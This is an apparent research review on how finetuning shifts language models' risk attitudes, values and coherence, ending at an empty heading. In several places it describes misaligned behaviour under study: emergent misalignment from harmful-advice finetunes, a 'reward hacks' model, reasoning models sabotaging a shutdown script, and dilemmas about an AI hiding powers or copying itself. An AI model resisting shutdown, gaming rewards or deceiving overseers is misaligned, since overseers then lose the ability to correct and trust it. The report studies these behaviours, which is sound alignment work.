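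A judge can score the recommended amount of shares and the number of warnings separately. Fewer warnings may matter even if the recommended amount stays the same, since a user might take a risk they would otherwise have avoided. Good advice depends on the user's circumstances, so the test should include both a retired person and a young one. If the finetuned model recommends more shares to both, its advice has become riskier.

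A model's self-description, like its agreeableness, can change because the model disclaims having preferences more or less often. A model asked to rate its willingness to take risks may answer 5 out of 10 because it describes itself as having no preferences. If it answers 8 after finetuning, it may have become more willing to take risks, or it may only have started answering as if it had preferences.

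The evidence that these measures reflect one underlying attitude is mixed. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) tested 50 models and found that those that described themselves as risk-loving also tended to take more risk in investment tasks. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) compared how six models ranked on three different tasks, which is a stricter test than repeating one task. However, Meyer and colleagues found more response bias in risk tests than in personality tests, and almost no consistency on tasks that balanced the position of the risky option. Their behavioural tasks were no more reliable than their questionnaires.

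### Models trained on risky choices

Finetuning can deliberately change a model's lottery preferences. Buchanan and Foster finetuned an open model to several chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched the targets. Such training can also change how a model describes itself.

In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 multiple-choice questions with GPT-4o's help, such as a choice between a guaranteed $50 and a 50 percent chance of $100. They finetuned GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to pick the riskier option every time, and finetuned other copies to pick the safer one. They kept words such as "risk" and "chance" out of the data, and the assistant's answers were only letters.

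When asked to describe its attitude to risk in one word, the GPT-4o model trained on risky choices answered "bold" 54 percent of the time, "aggressive" 23 percent and "reckless" 20 percent. The model trained on safe choices always answered "cautious". The original GPT-4o gave more varied answers, most often "balanced" or "cautious". The risky model also rated its liking for risk higher than the safe model did on a scale from 0 to 100. The differences were consistent across five training runs.

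This is strong evidence that the position moved. The two training sets contained the same questions and differed only in which letter was correct, so neither the format nor finetuning itself can explain the gap. Less hedging can't explain it either, because both sets contained only committed answers and moved the models to opposite sides. The self-descriptions are a side effect, since the training data contained none.

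The models' descriptions of other people also shifted. When a user asked how risk-seeking "my friend Lucy" was, the model trained on risky choices tended to call Lucy risk-seeking too, though the effect was weaker than in its description of itself. Part of the change may therefore have been a general tendency to say that people like risk. When the researchers added questions about six other people to the training data, with ordinary answers, this effect almost disappeared, even for people who weren't in the data, while the model's description of itself changed little. Asking about Lucy is therefore a useful negative control for any finetune that seems to make a model bolder.

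Cocola (2025) found in a follow-up experiment that the form of the training questions affects how models describe themselves. One set of GPT-4o models learned from the same kind of everyday choices, and another set from abstract lotteries with random probabilities and payoffs. Both sets learned to choose as intended. The models trained on everyday choices described their attitude to risk clearly, and the risky model's most common answer was "bold". The models trained on lotteries gave much noisier descriptions, and "optimistic" remained the most common word for both the risky and the cautious model. A model can evidently learn to prefer risky lotteries without coming to describe itself as a risk-taker.

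Training on everyday risky choices also changed preferences that had little to do with money. The risky model became more likely to prefer a high-stakes career, a crowded festival and "alternative conspiracy media". Training on lotteries had a weaker effect. The edgiest answer is option C in all three questions that Cocola prints, so the test should be repeated with the options in other orders.

### Alignment training and caution

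Ouyang and colleagues studied the reverse case, in which training for good behaviour seemed to make models more cautious. The first version of their paper, *How Ethical Should AI Be?* (2024), covered 30 models and focused its finetuning on Mistral 7B. The latest version covers 50 models, uses five measures of risk tolerance and finetunes five models on 178 examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) calls the effect of post-training on risk attitudes underexplored.

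Mistral 7B became much less willing to take risks. Its self-rated willingness to take risks fell from 6.28 to 4.05 out of 10. In a task where it divided an investment between an index fund and a government bond, its score for the share invested in the fund fell from 5.84 to 3.49 out of 10. In a betting task, its average stake fell from $5.65 to $1.05 out of $10. GPT-4o, which already gave the preferred answer to more than 90 percent of the ethical questions, barely changed. Across the five models, Ouyang and colleagues estimate that a 10 percent rise in ethical accuracy lowers risk-taking by 2 to 8 percent.

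Extra warnings can't explain these results, because the models replied with only a number or a letter. The examples of helpfulness and honesty made Mistral more cautious even though they didn't contain the word "risk". Something other than risk tolerance may still have changed. The most revealing evidence comes from a test in which the researchers told each model what attitude to adopt. The table shows the average stake out of $10.

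| Model | Told to love risk | Told to be neutral | Told to avoid risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral before finetuning | 8.16 | 7.16 | 1.78 |
| Trained on harmlessness | 9.00 | 4.39 | 0.10 |
| Trained on all three qualities | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that alignment creates a lasting aversion to risk that instructions can't easily override. The model trained only on harmlessness doesn't fit this conclusion, since it bet more than the original when told to love risk. The model trained on all three qualities bet $1.05 without an instruction about risk, but nothing with any such instruction. Risk aversion alone shouldn't make a model bet less when told to love risk, so this model may have stopped following this kind of instruction, or it may have used zero to decline the gamble. In the investment task, its answers also stayed between 3.4 and 3.9 whatever attitude the researchers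 asked for.

The betting question is also ambiguous about whether the payout includes the stake. It offers a 67 percent chance of losing the stake and a 33 percent chance to "win two and a half times the amount you bet". If the winner also keeps the stake, each dollar bet gains about 16 cents on average, and refusing to bet suggests risk aversion. If the payout includes the stake, each dollar bet loses about 18 cents on average, and someone who cares only about expected money should bet nothing. Finetuning that changed how Mistral interpreted the wording could therefore have changed its bets.

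In another task, the prompt lists six gambles from A to F in order of increasing risk, so a preference for early letters would look like caution. Missing answers also add uncertainty. In the betting task, the researchers replaced refusals with the model's average answer. For the five-model comparison, they ran more trials because some finetuned models gave a level of risk less often.

Mistral very probably became more cautious, since its scores fell on every measure. But Ouyang and colleagues compare the finetuned models with their starting models, so the harmless, helpful and honest content may not have caused the whole drop. Finetuning on 178 equally polite dialogues about neutral subjects would show how much of the caution comes from the format and tone.

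### What each pattern supports

The table lists patterns that a researcher might find when comparing a finetuned model with its starting model.

| Pattern after finetuning | Reading it supports | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rises with a statement and with its opposite | More acquiescence | Disagreement rises with both too, so the model hedges less; or both statements can be true |
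| Agreement rises with a statement and falls with its opposite | The position moved | The whole change comes from lost disclaimers or more extreme ratings |
| Agreeableness rises on ratings but not on pairs matched for desirability | A more flattering self-description | The pairs also miss a known difference in agreeableness |
| Replies sound warmer, but the model corrects false beliefs as often as before | A change of tone only | Corrections become rarer when users are sad or upset |
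| Advice becomes riskier, but lottery choices do not | Fewer warnings | The recommended amounts rise as well |
| Lottery choices become riskier, but self-description does not | A learned rule for lotteries | The effect disappears when the risky option changes position |
| The model describes itself and other people as bolder | A general readiness to use words about risk | The shift is clearly larger for the model than for other people |
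| Lotteries, recommended amounts and self-description all become riskier | Higher risk tolerance | A comparison finetune on neutral answers in the same format has the same effect |

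## Why training one trait moves other values

Finetuning a model on one trait can change others. For example, training a model to be warm also made it less accurate and more sycophantic. Researchers can map such connections by training many copies of a model, each on a different trait, and testing every copy on all the traits. *Side Effects of Character Training*, a 2026 paper, did this for eleven traits. Its results and similar experiments on values and political opinions help explain why the effects spread.

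### Eleven traits, each tested on all eleven

The starting model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open chat model. The traits were goodness, humour, impulsiveness, lovingness, a mathematical manner, misalignment, nonchalance, a poetic manner, remorse, sarcasm and sycophancy. A "constitution" of 10 to 15 statements describes each trait. The misalignment constitution, for example, favours advice that sounds helpful but misleads the user.

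The models learned their traits mainly through DPO. A stronger model with the constitution in its prompt wrote the preferred answers, and the rejected answers were the starting model's ordinary answers to the same prompts. The researchers then gave the trained models dilemmas about AI conduct and scored their answers against each constitution. The scores form a matrix with 11 cells for the trained traits and 110 for possible side effects.

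Training raised the intended trait by 156 points on average, on a scale where the starting model scores zero. Sycophancy rose most, by 241 points, and goodness least, by 15. As a side effect, training for any trait other than goodness lowered the goodness score. The sarcasm model also scored 140 on misalignment, higher than the model trained to be misaligned, which scored 115.

### How EigenBench produces the scores

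The scoring method in *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) is designed for traits on which reasonable judges can disagree, such as kindness, and has no answer key. Every model in a group answers the dilemmas and judges the other models' answers. Each comparison uses a dilemma, two answers and a judge, all drawn at random. The judge reads the constitution, comments on each answer and picks the better one or declares a tie, without knowing which models wrote them. Models don't see the constitution when they answer.

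An extended version of the Bradley-Terry model turns these comparisons into numbers T_ij, each the estimated probability that judge i would pick model j's answer as the best in the whole group. The score t_j of model j is then

$$t_j = \sum_i t_i T_{ij}, \qquad \text{Elo}_j = 1500 + 400 \log_{10}(N t_j)$$

where N is the number of models and the scores t sum to 1. Because t_i appears on the right-hand side, a judge's vote counts in proportion to the judge's own score. Suppose there are only two models. Model A picks its own answer as the best 60 percent of the time, and model B picks its own 80 percent of the time. A simple average of their votes gives A 0.4 and B 0.6. The formula gives A one third and B two thirds, since B's higher score also gives its votes more weight. B then leads by 120 Elo points. The average gain of 156 in the character experiment means that a trained model's score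 was about 2.5 times the starting model's.

This weighting assumes that a model which fits a constitution better is also better at judging whether others fit it. Chang and colleagues write that this is probably true for kindness but may not be for plain speaking. The assumption is hard to defend for misalignment, because a misaligned model may ignore the judging instructions. Yet in the misalignment part of the matrix, the votes of the sarcasm and misalignment models counted about twice as much as the starting model's. *Side Effects of Character Training* acknowledges the problem and suggests weighting all judges equally for such traits.

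Chang and colleagues found that the method's judgments agreed closely with people's. The method also reproduced the ranking of models on a science exam, GPQA, without access to the correct answers. These checks make the scores for humour or poetry fairly credible, but they don't show that the method works when some of the judges are misaligned.

### Sarcasm and misalignment

The gap between 140 and 115 corresponds to a score only about 15 percent higher, and the matrix contains just one trained model per trait, so another training seed could have reversed the order. It is safer to conclude only that the sarcasm model looked about as misaligned as the misalignment model.

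Some of that appearance may come from judges missing the irony. In one dilemma, an AI that runs a city's traffic system can hide its growing powers from officials. The sarcasm model mocked the idea and compared the AI to a traffic dictator. Most people would take this as opposition, but the judge took it as enthusiasm for deceiving the city. In another dilemma, the sarcasm model suggested that the AI's creator install a proper fail-safe, and the judge counted this as shifting responsibility.

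The researchers also tested the starting model with each constitution in its prompt, without training on it. Prompted sarcasm didn't raise the misalignment score in the same way, and the judges described it as a performance. If the judges had misread all irony, prompted sarcasm should have scored high too. However, the prompted model was sometimes easier to understand. In the printed example, it jokes about an AI that secretly collects a patient's health data but says outright that someone should shut the monitoring down.

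Evidence from inside the models suggests that the link between sarcasm and harmfulness is partly real. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) finetuned copies of four open models on either subtly harmful or good medical, legal or security advice. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into many features that each respond to a certain kind of text, to compare the copies. Harmful advice strengthened features for a mocking tone, manipulation and requests to bypass a model's restrictions. This comparison doesn't depend on whether a judge understands irony. Because the models were trained on harmful advice rather than sarcasm, the result supports an association between the two but doesn't show that training on sarcasm makes a model harmful.

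### Why goodness fell in almost every model

*Side Effects of Character Training* gives saturation as the most likely explanation for the fall in goodness. The starting model's developers had already trained it to be helpful, honest and harmless, so further training had much more room to lower its goodness than to raise it.

The training method may also have contributed to the drop in goodness scores. The rejected answers always came from the starting model, so every run made that model's ordinary, fairly good answers less likely, whether the preferred answers were poetic, mathematical or remorseful. To test this, the researchers could use the same method to train a model on a constitution that describes an unremarkable assistant. If its goodness score fell as much as the others', the traits would have little to do with the drop.

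The definition of goodness also matters. Training a model to be loving lowered its goodness, and training it to be good lowered its lovingness, because the two constitutions differ. Under the goodness constitution, the model should be honest even when the truth is hard to hear, while under the lovingness constitution it should avoid harshness and judgment. An answer that gently comforts a user can therefore score higher on lovingness and lower on goodness without becoming less ethical in the everyday sense.

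Prompting affected goodness less than training did. Several prompts raised it, including the one for misalignment, because the model refused to adopt the role and argued for transparency and consent instead.

### Inducing values with preference data

Developers train models on large collections of preferred and rejected answers, which express many values at once. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, took four public collections of this kind and had a language model list the values each answer expressed. For each of 15 values, including empathy, creativity, legality and deception, they kept only the pairs in which exactly one answer expressed the value, and always treated that answer as the preferred one. They then trained eight open models of 8 to 13 billion parameters on each value's pairs, using DPO.

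The test used 6,360 writing prompts about political issues, and related values rose together. Models trained for creativity also expressed more innovation, those trained for empathy expressed more understanding, and those trained for justice expressed more fairness. Some of these pairs are close to synonyms, so the language model that labelled the answers may have given two names to the same change.

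The changes in safety are harder to explain as labelling. When Arora and colleagues asked the models to carry out harmful instructions, those trained for empathy, honesty, legality or privacy refused more often than before, and those trained for violence or deception refused less often. Training for creativity reduced refusals even more, although creativity sounds harmless.

Training on each of the 15 values also made the models more validating and more inclined to express empathy. Since this happened with values as different as legality and humour, the particular value is unlikely to be the cause. The cause could be something all the training sets share, such as a tendency for preferred answers to be friendlier. Training on randomly chosen pairs from the same collections would have tested this.

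The trained models also had an instruction in their prompt to express the value, and that instruction probably accounts for much of the change. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, the target value appeared in 2.8 percent of answers at the start, 4.3 percent after training alone, 16.2 percent with the instruction alone and 21.5 percent with both. The changes in refusal and empathy come from training and the instruction combined. They show which values change together, but for chat models they are weak evidence about the effects of finetuning alone.

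### Opinion mixtures

No instruction complicates the results of Liu and colleagues, who trained three pretrained models on their mixtures of survey answers from two opposing groups. They rewrote each training question in 25 ways and set other questions aside for testing. To measure which group a model resembled, they used the agreement score

$$\text{Agr} = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}$$

where n_1 and n_2 count the questions on which the model gave the majority answer of group 1 or group 2. If 70 percent of the training answers come from group 1 and the agreement score is 0.9, training has amplified the imbalance.

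Liu and colleagues compared supervised finetuning alone with four longer sequences that added DPO, GRPO or both in either order. All five amplified the imbalance in the training data on the questions covered in training. Sequences that ended with GRPO amplified it least, and when the models reasoned before answering, their scores stayed close to the proportions in the data. The amplification also occurred with other training seeds, with full finetuning instead of LoRA, and with general task data mixed in.

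On questions held out of training, the models moved towards the same group but less strongly. These shifts count as side effects because the questions were new, but they are a mild case because the questions came from the same survey and divided the same two groups. The result suggests that a model learns both particular answers and a general lean towards one group, and that only the lean carries over to new questions.

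### Which stage of training moves values

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked four pretrained models through supervised finetuning and then preference training, using 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. Supervised finetuning changed the models' stances quickly. One 3-billion-parameter model's probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 in about the first 9 percent of its training on real chat conversations. About 72 percent of the relevant conversations in that dataset were neutral. Training the same model on synthetic instructions, most of them supportive in tone, made it more supportive of immigration instead.

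Preference training on two popular datasets changed stances much less, although one algorithm, SimPO, raised support for climate action by 0.27. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually differed in style and rarely in stance. When the researchers wrote new pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it, DPO raised support for immigration by 0.53, while PPO hardly changed it.

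The contrast between the preferred and rejected answers in each pair therefore matters more than the name of the training stage. Character training with DPO can have large effects because these answers differ sharply in character. Similarly, the ranking of values in Olmo 3, an open model with public versions from every training stage, changed considerably during supervised finetuning and DPO but little during the final reinforcement learning, which rewarded only answers that a program could check.

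### Inferring a speaker from the examples

One explanation for the spread applies the persona selection account of Marks and colleagues to ordinary opinions. The model infers what kind of speaker would give the answers in the training data. Someone who warns that office mandates hurt carers is probably more likely than average to favour shorter prison sentences. Finetuning the model to give the HR answers may therefore also make it more likely to express the associated views on crime.

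If this account is right, side effects should follow associations in human writing, and data with opposite slants should push other opinions in opposite directions, as the economics finetunes did. Side effects also shouldn't require harmful data. Betley, Cocola and colleagues tested this in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025) by finetuning a model to use outdated names for birds. The model then answered questions unrelated to birds as if it were living in the nineteenth century. Old bird names aren't unsafe, so damage to safety training is a poor explanation. A much better one is that the model inferred when the speaker lived.

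Who is speaking in the training data also seems to matter. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features linked to misalignment, and found stories about villains and domination. Finetuning on these documents didn't reliably make models misaligned, but finetuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same material did. A villainous reply in the Assistant's own voice is much stronger evidence about the Assistant's character than a story about a villain.

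Vetter and colleagues suggest that either the answer format or the phrasing typical of language models made the difference. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports that training models on human answers to chemistry questions from a public website also caused broad misalignment, which is evidence that such phrasing isn't necessary.

A behaviour should also spread less if the training context ties it to a character other than the usual Assistant. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) argues that the spread depends on how the persona evoked by the training context compares with the default one. The firm could use this idea by training its HR assistant with a prompt that describes a particular consultant, then testing it without the prompt.

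Some results don't fit the explanation that finetuning simply changes which speaker the model imitates. Liu and colleagues had politically slanted models answer 5,000 questions from each of three collections, which covered common sense, academic subjects and school mathematics, and then finetuned smaller models on the answers. In every combination they tried, the smaller models leaned towards the political group of the model that had produced their training data, even when that data consisted of maths solutions. If the smaller models inferred a partisan speaker, they did so from patterns that no human reader would recognise as political.

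*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* tested models on a moral questionnaire that they answered while role-playing. A measure of how consistently they repeated their answers fell by 75 percent on average after training on insecure code, and by 60 percent after training on secure code. If finetuning only gave the Assistant a new character, the models should still be able to play other characters as well as before. Finetuning evidently also did some damage that had little to do with the character of the speaker in the data.

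### Erosion of earlier training

In the erosion account, finetuning wears away earlier post-training. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) describes emergent misalignment as an instance of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier learning when it trains on a new task. On this account, effects spread because the same safety training supports many behaviours, such as refusing harmful requests and staying neutral on abortion, so weakening it changes all of them at once.

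If this explanation is right, finetuning on almost any content should weaken the traits that post-training added. Two results fit this prediction. In the character matrix, even training for poetry and mathematics lowered goodness. In the chemistry experiment, models became broadly misaligned after training on either the site's most upvoted or its most downvoted answers, though the downvoted ones had a larger effect. Vetter and colleagues also found that training on harmful advice weakened features for refusal, empathetic language and the model's identity as an assistant.

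Erosion alone can't explain why the content of the training data matters so much, either here or in OpenAI's experiment with the helpful-only GPT-4o. Models that Vetter and colleagues trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers 17 to 35 percent of the time, compared with less than 0.5 percent for models trained on the same amount of good advice.

Forgetting should make a finetuned model behave increasingly like the pretrained network it came from. This does happen to some extent, but forgetting doesn't explain everything, and the finetuning data determine much of the rest. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* compared a pretrained model with its misaligned version question by question. Questions that drew more harmful answers from the pretrained model tended to draw more from the misaligned one, but the average correlation was only about 0.3, which accounts for roughly 9 percent of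 the variation between questions.

Earlier values can also survive where a questionnaire no longer detects them. Liu and colleagues took models that all gave mostly Democratic answers after three stages of training, then trained them briefly on Republican answers. This flipped 83 percent of the Democratic answers in models whose first training stage had been Republican, compared with 41 percent in models whose first stage had been balanced. The early preference had apparently left a trace that made it easier to relearn, so later training may have hidden the preference rather than eroded it.

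### Values that share internal features

Another possibility is that different values depend on some of the same parts of the network, so changing those parts to alter one opinion would also alter others. This explanation is compatible with speaker inference, because the shared part could be the model's representation of a type of person.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked for such parts in four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. For each of six topics, including crime, race and the economy, they finetuned one copy of a model on left-leaning answers and another on right-leaning ones. They then measured how differently each neuron (a single computing unit) behaved in the two copies while processing the same text. Averaged over all positions in the text, a neuron's score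 is

$$S_i = \sqrt{\text{mean}\left[(a_i^{\text{right}} - a_i^{\text{left}})^2\right]}$$

where a_i is the neuron's activation. They called neurons with high scores on all six topics general political neurons. Neurons with high scores that weren't in this group were topic-specific. General neurons made up about 4.35 percent of the total and topic-specific ones about 0.65 percent.

To test what these neurons do, Zhang and colleagues recorded their activations in a right-leaning copy of the model and inserted them into the original while it wrote an answer. Inserting the general neurons' activations moved answers to the right on all topics, while inserting those of the neurons for one topic mainly moved answers on that topic. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed only the chosen neurons.

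The researchers then froze the general neurons during finetuning. If these neurons caused all of the spread to other topics, freezing them should have stopped it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the measure of spread fell from 0.63 to 0.42 on average across the six training topics, while freezing random neurons didn't reduce it. Zhang and colleagues report a reduction of about 20 percent, which matches the absolute drop of 0.21, but relative to the original spread the reduction is about a third. The relative reduction ranged from about half for finetunes on crime to 8 percent for finetunes on science.

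About two thirds of the spread therefore remained, either because other neurons took over or because the method missed some of the responsible neurons. The neurons may also not represent politics itself. Most of them are in the network's last layers, close to the choice of words, so some may control a blunt or conservative-sounding style. The judge had to label every answer left-leaning or right-leaning, which makes it harder to tell whether the model changed its position or only hedged less.

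Vetter and colleagues tested the idea of shared features on less closely related values. Strengthening a single feature in a well-behaved copy of Gemma 3 27B made 62 percent of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 percent after finetuning on harmful advice. The feature normally responds to attempts to turn an assistant into an "evil" or uncensored version of itself. Weakening suitable features in misaligned models reduced the rate to about 1 percent in the best cases. Changing randomly chosen features had almost no effect.

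These results show that one internal feature can influence many unrelated answers, as a shared-feature account requires, but not that finetuning normally works through the most powerful features. Only about 20 percent of the features Vetter and colleagues selected could cause misalignment, and the features that finetuning had changed most were no more effective at causing it than the others.

### Why models don't learn only the narrow lesson

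None of the three accounts explains why a model trained on reckless financial advice would become reckless about other subjects too. The model could in principle learn to be reckless only about money, which would fit the training data equally well because the data contain only financial questions.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports that Soligo and colleagues (2026) showed the general solution to be much easier to reach than the narrow one, on measures of efficiency and stability. A plausible reason is that the narrow solution also requires a rule limiting the reckless behaviour to finance, and training on financial questions alone never rewards that rule.

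*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* also reports a search for a narrow solution, which varied the learning rate schedule while training a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice. Among runs that fitted the training data equally well, none was meaningfully better aligned elsewhere. In most cases, the better a model fitted its narrow dataset, the more misaligned its other answers became. The search covered only one dataset and one kind of variation, so it doesn't show that narrow solutions can't be found. For example, adding ordinary answers on other topics to the data would directly reward a model for limiting the behaviour to financial advice.

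If models usually learn the general solution, the strength of a trait inside the training topic should predict its strength elsewhere. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports such a relationship for several model families. It measured how often answers showed a trained trait, such as sycophancy, inside the training domain (p_in) and outside it (p_out), and found that the rates roughly follow

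$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}) + b$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which stretches differences near 0 and 100 percent, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. If a is 1 and b is −1, for example, a trait that appears in 50 percent of answers on the training topic would appear in about 16 percent of answers elsewhere, and one that appears in 84 percent would appear in about 50 percent. A firm that trains its assistant longer to make the HR style more consistent should therefore expect the side effects to grow as well.

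## One changed view or several contradictory ones

Suppose the firm asks its HR assistant 20 times whether employers should recognise trade unions, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always). Before finetuning, every answer is a 3, and afterwards the average is 4. If every new answer is a 4, the model has moved to a consistent, mildly favourable view. But fifteen 5s and five 1s also average 4, and in that case the model firmly supports unions in most conversations and firmly opposes them in the rest. Asking more times would give a more precise average without making the answers more consistent.

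The argument's fourth premise is that the model holds its new view across repeated samples and wordings. Terry's sports-team models cast doubt on this, because their ratings varied more after finetuning and their explanations contradicted one another. But a badly chosen question can also produce contradictory answers, so researchers have to check the question before attributing the contradictions to the model.

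### Unclear questions and indifferent choices

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat et al., 2026) defines two answers as incompatible if no single agent could sincerely endorse both. A model is incoherent on a question to the extent that its repeated answers are incompatible. Even a perfectly coherent agent may vary its answers if the question is ambiguous or the agent is indifferent, so a researcher has to rule out both explanations before calling a model incoherent.

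A question is ambiguous if it has several reasonable readings. Graham and colleagues cite an experiment by Schlatter and others in which reasoning models were told to work through a series of problems and to allow themselves to be shut down. The models often sabotaged the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda later found that most of this resistance disappeared when the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems. The models had probably resolved the conflict between the two instructions differently in different samples.

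In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes by replying only "A" or "B". When GPT-4o had to choose between receiving $3,000 and a car, it always answered "A", whichever outcome came first. Changing the sum to $10,000 or $1,000 changed its choice. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that some models always pick the same letter to express that they have no preference when the format doesn't allow that answer.

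### Forced choices between lives

The main dispute about indifference concerns whether GPT-4o values people differently by nationality. Mazeika and colleagues asked about each pair of outcomes 20 times, ten times in each order. They then gave each outcome x an average utility m_x and a variance v_x. The predicted probability of choosing x over y is

$$P_{xy} = \Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}$$

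with Φ as the cumulative normal distribution. This is a close relative of the Bradley-Terry model. For a set of 500 varied outcomes, the fitted utilities predicted 92.0 percent of GPT-4o's choices on pairs left out of the fit, compared with 50.3 percent for a program that chose at random.

"Utility Engineering" modeled the utility of N lives from a given country as U = a ln(N) + b, then calculated how many lives from one country had the same utility as one life from another. By this measure, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American lives.

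A model can have an exchange rate this large with only a weak preference between countries if its choices depend little on the number of lives. When two countries have the same a, the rate is e raised to the difference in b divided by a. With a at 0.2 and a difference in b of 0.46, the rate is about ten to one. But if each outcome has a variance of 1, the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life only 63 percent of the time.

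Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison for the same 11 countries with two rating scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" for every pair, so all 11 countries scored 0.50. Khan and colleagues conclude that the ranking came largely from the forced-choice format, not from a stable preference.

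Their result makes the ten-to-one rate a poor guide to what GPT-4o would say if it could decline to choose, but indifference alone can't explain the ranking. If GPT-4o had always picked "A" for every pair of countries, averaging over both orders would have given every country the same score, so something consistently influenced its forced choices. Graham and colleagues suggest weak cues, such as surface associations with the countries' names. Mazeika and colleagues had noted that a model may deny such a preference when asked outright, so "No preference" could also be a trained denial.

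An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by keeping the neutral option and making the numbers unequal, for example 12 lives in one country and 10 in another. A model that values all lives equally should choose the 12 whichever country they are in, while a model that really ranks lives by country should sometimes choose the 10.

The social-bias preferences in *To Compare, or Not to Compare* persisted when a neutral option was available, but GPT-4o's preferences between countries did not. A researcher studying a finetune should therefore ask each question with and without a neutral option. If the finetune changes only the forced choices, and the model still chooses the neutral option when it is available, the finetune may have changed an association without changing a value.

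It also helps to offer separate answers for indifference and ambiguity. *Mind the Gap* left both kinds of answer out of its ranking of values and reported their frequency separately.

### Choices that don't fit together

A model may not apply the same preference to a new case, even when a utility function fits its choices well. If it prefers A to B, for example, it should also prefer an improved A to B. To test this, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took 100 of the outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues had used and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. They compared every version with 30 other statements and checked whether the model ever became less likely to choose an outcome when it was made more attractive.

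On average, only 59.5 percent of the ladders passed across 16 model configurations. When the models compared two versions directly, they picked the more attractive one 97 percent of the time, so they could tell which was better. Without step-by-step reasoning, they did worst on personal freedom and religion, at about 40 percent, and best on the protection of life and species, at 68 percent. Value surveys often cover topics like personal freedom and religion.

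The test counts a single small dip as a failure, but it passes a model whose choices don't respond to the improvements at all, because those choices never get worse. This leniency may have helped the top scorer, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, which passed 80.1 percent of the time but also had the lowest share of ladders with a significant upward trend, 58 percent.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, propose that some contradictions come from a mixture of rankings that are each consistent. Suppose a model uses each of three rankings a third of the time: A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B. Two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, so the pooled answers form a cycle.

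Chawla and colleagues fitted such mixtures to the choices of seven open models. For dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. But the fit to OLMo 3 7B's comparisons of US city populations also required 4.9 rankings. City populations are a factual matter, so the extra rankings may sometimes be rules of thumb rather than systems of values.

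### Twenty answers to each of 175 questions

Graham and colleagues tried to write questions for which contradictory answers couldn't be explained by ambiguity or indifference. Each of their 175 questions is short and has either high stakes or a clear-cut answer. One asks whether it is okay to keep the cash from a lost wallet and post the wallet back. Another comes from a user who has had four beers and wants to drive home. Others ask about the model itself, such as whether it would copy itself to servers outside its developers' control. The model answers in its own words, so it can say that a question is unclear or that it has no preference, and if it does so every time, that counts as one position.

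They put each question to each model 20 times. A judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then read all 20 answers together and sorted them into groups that were incompatible with each other. The measure of incoherence is the entropy of the groups,

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

where p_k is the share of answers in group k and the logarithm is natural. If all 20 answers agree, H is 0. If they split evenly into two positions, then

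$$H = -(0.5 \log 0.5 + 0.5 \log 0.5) = \log 2 \approx 0.69$$

Raising e to the power of H gives the effective number of positions, which is 2 here. A single dissenting answer among 20 gives an H of about 0.20, or 1.2 effective positions. The HR assistant's 15 to 5 split on trade unions gives an H of 0.56, or about 1.8 effective positions.

The judge was reliable in most of the checks. When it sorted the same answers again in a different order, it reached the same verdict 92 percent of the time on whether they contained more than one position. It also sorted all 87 artificial sets correctly, including those with one dissenting answer among 20. A much smaller judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, matched its verdict 92 percent of the time. A comparison with an automatic clustering of the texts is less informative. The clustering split 95 percent of the sets that the judge had split, but it found an average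 of 6.3 groups per set, compared with the judge's 1.5, so it would have split most sets anyway.

The 16 ordinary chat models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, averaged an entropy of 0.06, or about 1.06 effective positions per question. Each gave a single position on 71 to 94 percent of the questions. The narrow finetunes, all made from GPT-4.1, raised the entropy by 0.10 to 0.85. The insecure-code model reached 0.89, or about 2.4 effective positions. The other finetunes included Econ-Left and Econ-Right, a "reward hacks" model that learned to exploit the stated measure of success instead of doing the task, and a "Wolf" model trained on innocuous facts that together match Adolf Hitler's biography.

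Some of this scatter may reflect general damage to the models. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, GPT-4.1 scored 94 percent, while the two most incoherent models, insecure-code and reward-hacks, scored 78 and 74 percent. But most of the other finetuned models scored 93 to 95 percent and still contradicted themselves more than ordinary models, so models can become incoherent without losing mathematical skill.

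### Confused identities

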